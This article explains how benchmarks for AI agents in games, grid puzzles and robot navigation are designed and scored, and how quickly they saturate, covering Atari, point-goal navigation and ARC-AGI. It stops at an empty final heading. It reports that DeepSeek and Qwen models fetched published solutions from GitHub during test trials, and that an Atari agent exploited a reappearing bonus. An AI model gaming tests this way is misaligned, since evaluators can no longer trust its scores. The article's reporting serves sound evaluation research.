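# Benchmarks for AI agents in games, visual puzzles and physical tasks, and how quickly they saturate

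## What these tests measure and when they count as saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers have long used games as benchmarks. *StarBench* (2025) recounts that chess tested early rule-based programs, and that Atari games and StarCraft II later tested systems that learn by trial and error. Current benchmarks also include visual puzzles, questions about images and video, and chores for real or simulated robots. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that benchmark scores guide decisions about releasing AI systems and inform policy.

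The best scores on some of these tests rose from near zero to near the maximum within months, while other tests stayed hard for years. The difference depends partly on the AI systems and partly on each test's design and scoring.

### The parts of a benchmark

Keyhouse is a hypothetical benchmark of fifty houses, each shown from above on a ten-by-ten grid. In each house, a figure starts at the front door and has to pick up a key and get out through a locked back door within 100 moves. A system's score is the share of houses it completes. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the same ingredients: curated data, specific tasks and measures of success that the makers set in advance. It also describes benchmarks as proxies. Nobody can test a system in every situation it might meet, so a sample of tasks has to stand in for the rest. A high score in Keyhouse is interesting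 only if systems that score well also tend to be good at finding their way and planning ahead elsewhere.

The house, with its walls, key and rules, is the environment. An agent is an AI system that acts in an environment step by step and sees the result of each action. Keyhouse would be an embodied task if the figure were a wheeled robot in a real flat or a physics simulation of one, because the system would then act through a body that moves in a space and would have to deal with the effects of its own movements.

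The policy is the trained program that turns each observation into an action. In robotics, it is often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A general-purpose language model can also play Keyhouse, but only with surrounding software called a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by what it controls: what reaches the model, how the model's choices become actions, and when the attempt stops. In Keyhouse, the harness might convert the picture into a list of squares, keep notes on the rooms already searched, and break "go to the kitchen" into single steps.

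Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial. It distinguishes the outcome of a trial from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say that it has left a house, but the score should depend on where its character is.

### Design choices behind a score

A designer of Keyhouse has to decide whether the system sees the raw image, a grid of symbols, or a description in words. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual training environments, compared agents that learned four tasks from images alone with agents that also received a text caption. Captions helped on all four. On a puzzle about finding the longest path, the image-only agent made little progress, while the captioned one soon came close to the best possible result. The image-only agent evidently struggled mainly with reading the picture, so its low score is weak evidence about its ability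 to plan a path.

The actions an agent is permitted matter in a similar way. A Keyhouse agent may have to choose every step, or it may pick from a menu of ready-made plans. *Where It Breaks* (2026), a study of agents that play Pac-Man, describes both arrangements. The researchers first had the model play text mazes one move at a time. Before training, it never cleared the last tier of mazes from a normal start, even though it had no images to interpret. They then switched to screenshots and added a harness that used the game's internal state to generate and check candidate strategies, so the model only had to choose among them. Success in that setup is partly due to the harness. *StarBench* criticises game benchmarks in general for mixing up perception, control and assistance.

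How much a harness adds seems to depend on the kind of task. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), language models that played games without a harness scored so poorly that their results barely differed. With aids for perception and memory, they scored well above random play. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the useful aid was a symbolic copy of the board, which the harness read from the game's data. In 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, the useful aid was memory. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found the same pattern with ten models and four games.

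The choice of harness seems to matter less in programming tasks than in games. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a plain rerun. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Games probably differ because a game harness may supply a board that the model could not make out on the screen, whereas any coding harness gives the model readable text.

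In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model together with its tools, since that is how the system will run in practice. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence evaluators credit to a model will then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

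Keyhouse could use the same fifty houses every time or build new ones for each test. If the houses stay the same, an agent can score well by memorising them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem with agents that operate apps through the screen. The team recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a script that replayed them blindly. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On the team's own benchmark, DigiWorld, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

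If a policy completes a given house with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A policy that succeeds only 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of producing a usable recording within ten tries. If nothing in the house changes, the script can then succeed on every later visit by replaying that recording.

Blind replay is an extreme example of a shortcut, which is a way to score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. A milder one would be a policy that heads for the top-left room because the designer of Keyhouse usually put the key there. A perturbation test, which repeats a benchmark with one feature changed, would expose this shortcut by moving only the key.

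Contamination is the presence of test tasks, their solutions or close variants in a system's training data. This could happen if, for instance, players had posted Keyhouse walkthroughs online. The usual defence, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, is a private set of test tasks that developers never see. An agent with internet access may also be able to look up solutions during the test. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection.

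Designers also choose a scoring rule. Under the rule above, an agent that finds the key but runs out of moves at the back door scores zero, the same as one that never leaves the hall. A progress score would give the first agent some credit, and Anthropic advises partial credit for any task with several components. An efficiency score would compare the number of moves with the shortest route, so it could still separate agents that all get out. Designers must decide how to treat repeated attempts as well. An agent that succeeds on 75% of tries will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, but on all three only about 42% of the time.

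Finally, a human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers and used the best human attempt at each task. An agent that completes 85% of the houses in Keyhouse could easily beat the first kind of baseline but not the second.

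*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) adds that sampling people of all ages and states of health, including babies, would make "human level" easier to reach than sampling only healthy, educated people. A human score therefore means little without a description of the people tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications those people had, and how the human test differed from the AI test.

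### How few trials blur a score

Both the policy and the environment may involve chance, so a success rate is only an estimate. Suppose a policy has a true success probability p and makes n independent trials. The observed rate then has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 8 successes in 10 trials, using 0.8 for the unknown p, the standard error is almost 13 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 55% to 105%, although a success rate cannot exceed 100%. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the formula gives an error of zero, which wrongly implies that the success rate is known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that intervals of this kind are usually too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson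 interval.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate rather than the observed one. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval is about 49% to 94%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper that used ten trials per task, notes that 10 successes out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and 0 out of 10 with one as high as 28%.

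Comparing two policies is harder still. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each may be noise. Telling those rates apart takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the gap. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark that runs ten trials per task, recommends treating its single-task results as coarse indicators and running at least 100 trials for anything finer. Its average over all tasks is much steadier because it draws on many more trials.

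More trials do not help with every question. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tries, not how many times it tries each one. Similarly, a thousand trials in one Keyhouse house would give a precise figure for that house but hardly any information about houses in general.

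### Saturation, stagnation, human level and mastery

The floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scores need not be 0% and 100%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) notes that random guessing gets half the answers right when there are two equally common options, and that mislabelled examples can put a perfect score out of reach. If a drawing error walled off the key in three of Keyhouse's fifty houses, no agent could score above 94% without cheating. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the ceiling.

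Errors in a test can make it look less saturated than it is. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed such errors and used a less restrictive harness.

A benchmark is saturated when its best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer show which is better. Akhtar and colleagues define the term this way and have built a numerical index on that definition. Small differences between systems take many trials to detect. If two Keyhouse agents had true success rates of 97% and 98%, the calculation above that gave 356 trials for 60% and 70% would give about 3,800 per agent. But the better agent would fail a third less often, which could matter a good deal to someone who relies on it. Anthropic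 also warns that only the hardest tasks remain unsolved near the ceiling, so a large gain in capability may add very little to the score.

When a benchmark stagnates, the best systems are also indistinguishable, but their scores are far below the ceiling. Five Keyhouse agents might all score about 20% because they share a weakness, or because the test is too noisy or faulty to separate them. Ott and colleagues mention that researchers may also have lost interest and stopped trying. They found many benchmarks where scores stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, so a stagnant score may not be a lasting limit. Akhtar and colleagues concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice, because reliable estimates of a benchmark's noise and true ceiling are rare.

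Agents can exceed human level before a benchmark saturates. If the average adult completes 70% of the houses, agents at 75%, 85% and 95% all exceed that baseline, but with enough trials the benchmark can still rank them. A benchmark could also saturate while agents remain below expert level, for example if several agents score 97% and expert players complete every house.

A high score does not prove that a system has mastered the underlying ability. A script that replays recorded actions could complete all fifty fixed houses and fail in a fifty-first. Ott and colleagues cite language benchmarks on which systems outscored people largely by picking up quirks of the test data, which did not help them on other data. But Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a test is a valid measure of a well-defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean that systems really have learned to do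 the task.

When systems reach a test's ceiling, evaluators can no longer use it to rank them or to show that they lack an ability. To argue that a system is unable to do something, evaluators need tasks that it fails, and good reason to think that a broken task or poor harness didn't cause the failure. If the system passes every task, they learn that its ability reaches at least that far without learning its upper limit. This uncertainty can affect how companies release their models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

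## Atari games and indoor navigation, two tests beaten by 2020

By 2020, one AI agent had passed the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari test, and others could navigate almost perfectly to a given point in simulated houses. Both tests became hard again when researchers changed the conditions. Atari tests now limit agents to two hours of practice instead of years, or require them to move a real joystick, and navigation tests have used real robots in real homes.

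### The Atari test and its scoring rule

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that connects an agent to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. The agent normally receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and picks one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The researchers chose Atari games because they vary widely, were designed to challenge people, and came from outside developers who could not have tailored them to any AI method. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the console's speed, which makes very long training practical.

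Under the original rules, researchers were supposed to tune their agents on five games and then test them on 50 others, ideally only once. Many later researchers ignored this split. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that some tuned their settings on the whole set of games, or even separately for each game.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

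100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score of a policy that picks actions at random. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a person in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. An agent that scores 16.1 gets 100 × 14.4 / 28.8 = 50%, and one that scores 289.7 gets 1,000%. In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the person wins by 14.6. The largest possible win is 21 points, so even a perfect agent gets only 118%. An average over many games can therefore depend mostly on the few that allow scores far above the human score.

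### From the deep Q-network to Agent57

The first agents that Bellemare and colleagues tried beat simple baselines, such as random play, in 40 of 55 games. The breakthrough came in 2015 with the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DQN is a neural network that takes the last four frames as input and estimates how much future reward each action would bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The team trained a separate copy on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings for all of them and about 38 days' worth of play for each.

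The human baseline was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes. In 29 games, DQN scored more than 75% of the tester's normalised score, which the team counted as human level. Games that required longer plans, such as the labyrinth game Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge.

By 2019, MuZero had passed the human score in 51 of the usual 57 Atari games, and R2D2 had passed it in 52. In the rest, the agents often learned almost nothing. MuZero reached 27,469% of the human score in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Some of the remaining games gave no reward until the agent had made hundreds of suitable moves. In others, the reward came too late for the agent to tell which moves had earned it. In Skiing, for example, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but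 learns the total only at the end of the run.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) built on an earlier agent that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Some are trained mostly to find unfamiliar situations, while others are trained mostly to score points and give more weight to later rewards. Before each round, a controller picks a policy, usually favouring those that have recently scored well. Agent57 passed the human baseline in all 57 games, although its mean score of 4,766% was lower than MuZero's 5,662%. When each game's score was capped at 100% before averaging, so that a huge score in one game could not hide a failure in another, Agent57 got 100% and MuZero about 90%.

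Agent57 needed far more practice than the human tester. It passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. The team reported the best average score that Agent57 reached at any point in training, a measure that Machado and colleagues had already warned is biased upwards and hides unstable learning.

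Later agents learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for MEME, a successor to Agent57. In the game Alien, MEME scored 41,049 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had only 3,094 after a billion. The human reference score is 7,128.

### How strong the human baseline was

Before Mnih and colleagues used the professional tester, Bellemare and colleagues had used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in the submarine game Seaquest. The professional's reference score is 42,055. An agent with 1,000 points would have easily beaten the beginner, but it gets about 2% on the scale set by the professional.

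In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected human world records for 58 games. The median record is about 4,400% on the usual scale. They rescaled scores so that each game's record counted as 100%, and removed the usual 30-minute limit on a game because people had needed hours to set their records. Their best agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

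Some of its weaknesses came from its training. Like DQN, it treated every reward as at most one point, so in Bowling it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist it found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out.

The study came out before Agent57, and agents have since moved closer to the records. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, one of the strongest Atari agents, has a mean of 77% on the world-record scale, compared with 31% for Rainbow-IQN. On the ordinary scale, LBC averages more than 11,000%. So agents still had room to improve on the 57 games in 2025, but only by a much stricter standard than the one Agent57 had met. World records are arguably too strict a test of "human level", because a record is one person's best game while an agent's score is an average over many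 games.

### Randomly repeated actions

An agent could do well on the original Atari test by replaying recorded actions, a weakness that D'Oro and colleagues later exploited on OSWorld. The console has no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. Some of Machado's co-authors wrote a program called the Brute to show how much this mattered. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally changes a move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

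Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. A recording that changes action 20 times then has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of making every change on time. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay. In Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Some researchers had instead made agents wait a random time at the start of a game, but everything after the wait was still predictable, and programs like the Brute still did well.

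Toromanoff and colleagues retested the Rainbow agent with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no signal when it lost a life. Its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the world record. That drop is nearly as large as the whole improvement from DQN to Rainbow under matched rules, so Atari scores from papers with different rules are hard to compare.

### Two hours of practice

The version of the Atari test that is still hard allows only 100,000 actions of practice. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) credits it to Kaiser and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020. Each action lasts four frames, so an agent gets 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, about as much as the professional tester had. Agent57 practiced Skiing for 195,000 times as long. The limited test uses only 26 games and leaves out those that need advanced exploration or memory,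 so it is easier than the full set in that respect.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, is one of the best-known agents for this test. It uses a large network, learns from each stored experience many times, and regularly resets part of the network so that it does not fit its few experiences too closely. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), BBF has a mean of 225% but a median of 92%, and it beats the human score in only 12 of the 26 games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes an agent that learns a model of each game and practises inside it. That agent's mean is 157% and its median is 71%.

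Because a few easy games inflate the mean, many researchers now report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks that share their estimates, which raised the interquartile mean from 84% of the human score to 96%. A single network about as large as all five combined reached 72%. They had to replay stored experience less often than BBF was designed to, which probably explains why another paper reports 104.5% for BBF.

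As of late 2026, agents with two hours of practice are roughly at human level in a typical game and still well below it in many others. The two-hour limit applies only to play, not computing, and Feigenbaum and colleagues' agent needed eight times as much computing as BBF for its improvement. Researchers also sometimes help their agents with individual games. In Freeway, where the player earns nothing until a chicken has crossed the whole road, the *DyMoDreamer* team made the agent's choices far less random so that it would not wander about. But people start with knowledge that agents lack. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a person knows without being told to climb ladders and avoid skulls.

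### A robot at the joystick

In the emulator, the game pauses while an agent decides what to do. In *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), the game runs at normal speed while a robot watches a small screen through a camera and uses three motors to operate an ordinary Atari joystick. The system costs less than $1,000 to build. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to a change on the screen, similar to a person's reaction time, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action.

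The robot learned six games from scratch, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, and improved at all of them with five and a half hours of practice per run. The runs took about 145 hours in total, without human intervention. The team measured average reward over time but did not compare the robot with people, so the experiment demonstrates that it learned but does not establish that it played at a human level.

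When they moved trained policies to a second robot of the same design, the policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In the two games where the team let the policy keep learning on the new robot, it improved again. This problem doesn't occur in an emulator, where every copy of the joystick is identical.

### Walking to a point in a scanned house

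Point-goal navigation is an embodied task simulated in three-dimensional scans of real buildings, mostly homes and offices. An agent starts in a building it has never seen, with no map, and has to reach a point such as "5 metres north, 10 metres east". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

Besides the success rate, researchers use an efficiency score called SPL, "success weighted by path length", from which the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 later borrowed. Each attempt, or episode, scores

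S × l / max(p, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. SPL is the average over all episodes. Suppose the shortest route is 10 metres in each of three episodes. An agent that walks 10 metres in the first, walks 12.5 metres in the second and never finds the target in the third scores 1, 0.8 and 0. Its success rate is 67% and its SPL is 0.6. An SPL of 1 may be unattainable in an unfamiliar building, because even a sensible explorer sometimes picks the wrong door.

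In one early comparison, learned policies with only 5 million steps of practice lost to classical programs that build a map and plan a route on it, but they won with 75 million steps. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) extended training to 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years at one step per second. This took under three days, with simulations running on 64 graphics processors that regularly combined their training results. Processors simulating slow, complicated buildings had to stop early once most of the others had finished.

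The agent with the best SPL scored 0.969 on the validation buildings, where it reached the target in 99.7% of episodes. On the separate test buildings, it scored 0.948 and reached the target in 98.0% of episodes. The team had also used the validation buildings to choose the final version of each agent. The often-quoted figure of one failure in a thousand comes from a slightly smaller agent on the validation buildings, and that agent failed about 12 times in a thousand on the test buildings. Both agents left almost no room for improvement on the benchmark.

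This success depended partly on a perfect position sensor, which always told the agent where it was relative to the target. An agent with only a colour camera, trained for the same 2.5 billion steps, had an SPL of 0.15. But on routes of 20 to 25 metres, an agent with the sensor and no camera scored only about 0.3, against 0.95 for one that could also see depth. The agents had evidently learned to find their way around obstacles, but they did not have to work out where they were.

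### Finding objects in real homes

Finding "a chair" is harder than moving to known coordinates, because the agent has to search for the object and recognise it. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three approaches to this task on a wheeled robot. The classical approach builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area. The modular approach also builds a map, but uses a trained network to choose where to look. The end-to-end approach uses a single policy to turn camera images, the robot's position and the object's name directly into movements.

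The robot searched for chairs, couches, potted plants, toilets, televisions and beds in six previously unseen homes. Each approach got 60 attempts. The classical approach succeeded in 80% of them and the modular approach in 90%, compared with 78% and 81% in simulation. The end-to-end approach succeeded in 23% of its attempts, down from 77% in simulation.

The last comparison combines two different policies. Before the main test, the team had tried four end-to-end variants in one of the homes and in a scanned copy of it, with ten attempts per policy in each:

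| Policy | Simulated benchmark | Scanned copy of one home | The real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end 1: trained for the benchmark's camera | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end 2: trained for the robot's camera | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| End-to-end 3: as 2, with object recognition learned from real photos | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| End-to-end 4: as 3, trained only by imitation | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
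| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

The variant that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded in the real home. The fourth variant did best there, so the team tested it in all six homes, where its success rate fell to 23%, from 48% in simulation. The Wilson interval for 23% of 60 attempts runs from about 14% to 35%, well below 48%. Two smaller differences could be chance, namely the modular approach's lead over the classical one and the fourth variant's three successes against the third's one.

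Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end policy's mistakes to simulated rooms not looking quite like real ones. The policy reacts to the images at every step, so its mistakes accumulate. The mapping approaches first reduce the camera images to a floor plan with labelled objects, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. The team could also give these approaches an object recogniser trained on real photos without retraining the rest of the system.

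The simulator was misleading in the other direction too, and a developer who relied on it to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problem. More than half of the modular approach's failures in simulation came from errors in recognising objects, often because the scans were poor. No real-world attempt failed for that reason. Five of its six real-world failures were due to the depth sensor, which could give wrong readings for mirrors and television screens. The simulator assumed perfect depth readings.

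These percentages cover only policies from 2022 and six common kinds of object, so they are a poor guide to how well robots find things in homes in 2026. But they show that simulated scores could rank policies in the wrong order. Among the four end-to-end variants, the best in simulation was one of the two that never succeeded in the real home.

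## Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs any one task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By that measure, Agent57's success in the Atari game Skiing would count for little, because it needed about 41 years' worth of play to pass the human score. With his proposal, Chollet published the test now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of small puzzles on coloured grids that each follow a different rule.

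AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. The winner of that year's contest scored 24.03% on hidden tasks, and the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%.

### One puzzle in words

In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task shows at least two pairs of grids, and typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only concepts that children usually acquire before the age of four, such as the concept of an object.

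An invented puzzle has three input-output pairs on black backgrounds. The first input contains a blue square of four cells and a single red cell, and the output contains only the square, now red. In the second pair, a yellow line of three cells and a single green cell become a green line. These two pairs fit the rule "give every larger shape the colour of the single cell, then erase that cell". But the third input has a magenta cross, a short orange bar and a single blue cell, and its output contains only the cross, now blue. The bar is gone, so the rule must be to keep the largest shape, paint it the colour of the single cell and erase everything else.

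The test grid contains a grey L of six cells, a yellow square of four cells and a single red cell. The correct answer is a red L on a black background. A solver that colors the L correctly but leaves the yellow square in place gets no credit for that attempt.

### Searching for a program

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations, such as "find the largest shape" or "mirror the grid". The solver runs each operation alone on the example inputs, then every sequence of two, then three, and so on. It keeps the sequences that reproduce every example output and applies one of them to the test grid.

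The invented puzzle might take four operations: find the largest shape, find the single cell, copy the colour and erase the rest. A library of n operations allows nᵏ sequences of k steps. With 100 operations, a computer can search all 100 million four-step sequences, but the 10²⁰ ten-step sequences are too many to search. The search also fails whenever a puzzle needs an operation that isn't in the library. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the best private score had reached only 33% when the contest restarted in 2024.

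### Training on the puzzle itself

The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the system adjusts them for each new puzzle, using the puzzle's own examples.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026) outline the method in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. The ARChitects first trained a language model to write grids as text. During the contest, they trained it further on each task's example pairs. A common way to do this is to hide one example's output and have the model predict it from the other pairs. The invented puzzle has three pairs, so it gives three exercises. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in total, and swapping colours gives many more.

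The adjusted model then generated several candidate answers to the real test grid. To choose among them, the system presented the puzzle in different orientations and checked the probability the model assigned to each candidate in each orientation. The correct answer should stay probable in all of them, whereas a wrong one may be probable in only one.

### Reasoning in words

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's model o3. The model solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks within the leaderboard's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

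o3 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On a grid puzzle, such a model can suggest a rule in words, apply it to the examples, notice a mismatch and try another rule. Its weights stay the same throughout, and only the text it is working from changes. Chollet and colleagues compare the chain of thought to a program in ordinary language, which the model keeps revising. These programs can get very long. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word), while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

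Language models grew much larger between 2019 and 2024 but made little progress on the puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even in March 2026, the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first. So ARC-AGI-1 detected a real change in what AI systems could do that many other tests of the time missed.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the offline contest

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules take more steps, interact with each other or give symbols a meaning within the puzzle. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that people need about 300 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. An earlier paper on ARC-AGI-2 gave a lower average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds), which is still several times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

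Contest entries run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, which are modest by the standards of AI companies. They have 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes per task. Half of the tasks are "semi-private" and are used for the running scores. ARC Prize also uses this half to test commercial models over the internet, so some of it could leak. Scores on the other half, which is private, determine the winner.

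In 2025, the winning team, NVARC from Nvidia, refined the ARChitects' approach. It trained a small language model on 3.26 million examples, many of them variants of computer-generated puzzles, and then used test-time training. It scored 24.03% at a cost of about $0.20 per task.

Commercial models did better because they could use far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues verified a score of 31% for Gemini 3 Pro at $0.81 per task. Poetiq, a startup, put the same model in a harness that repeatedly criticised and revised its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. The Decoder reported in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) that Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in late December 2025, for less than $8 per task. That score was on the public tasks, which developers can study.

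The offline entries caught up in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private tasks and that four teams passed 85%, the contest's long-standing target. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. That equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks; the half is possible because some tasks have several test grids and allow partial credit. If each task counts as one trial, the Wilson interval runs from about 85% to 95%, so the contest can't reliably separate systems that score within a few points of each other at this level. ARC-AGI-2 is close to saturated even for systems that run on four modest processors.

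### How one of the top systems works

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. The system runs several copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely downloadable reasoning model. Each copy works on a puzzle independently, writing and testing programs that transform the grids. A refiner stage then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. Like the 2020 winner, the system looks for a program that fits the examples, but the model can write any code instead of combining operations from a fixed library.

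Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's computer, whose four processors have 96 gigabytes of memory between them. The model has at least 125 billion parameters, which would take up about 250 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. It consists largely of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few are active for any one token. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest with three bits per parameter. He then trained the compressed model to imitate the original, to limit the loss in quality. A small helper model saves time by guessing the next few tokens, which the main model checks all at once. One of the final entries also used weights trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

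Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, and a comparison with Nguyen and Trinh's entry supports him. They used the same Qwen model and hardware, and they also removed experts and gave the model a tool for checking programs, but their best score on the semi-private tasks was 56.67%. The gap of about 30 points must come from how the two teams compressed, trained and organised the model.

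Nguyen and Trinh also show how much a model's score depends on how it uses its time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, can write only about 62,000 tokens per test grid in 12 hours, enough for one long attempt but not two. Nguyen and Trinh raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how it ran. For example, the model started a long first attempt at every grid before starting any second attempt, then wrote a program to check each answer. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model with no time limit.

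### Two solvers or the average person

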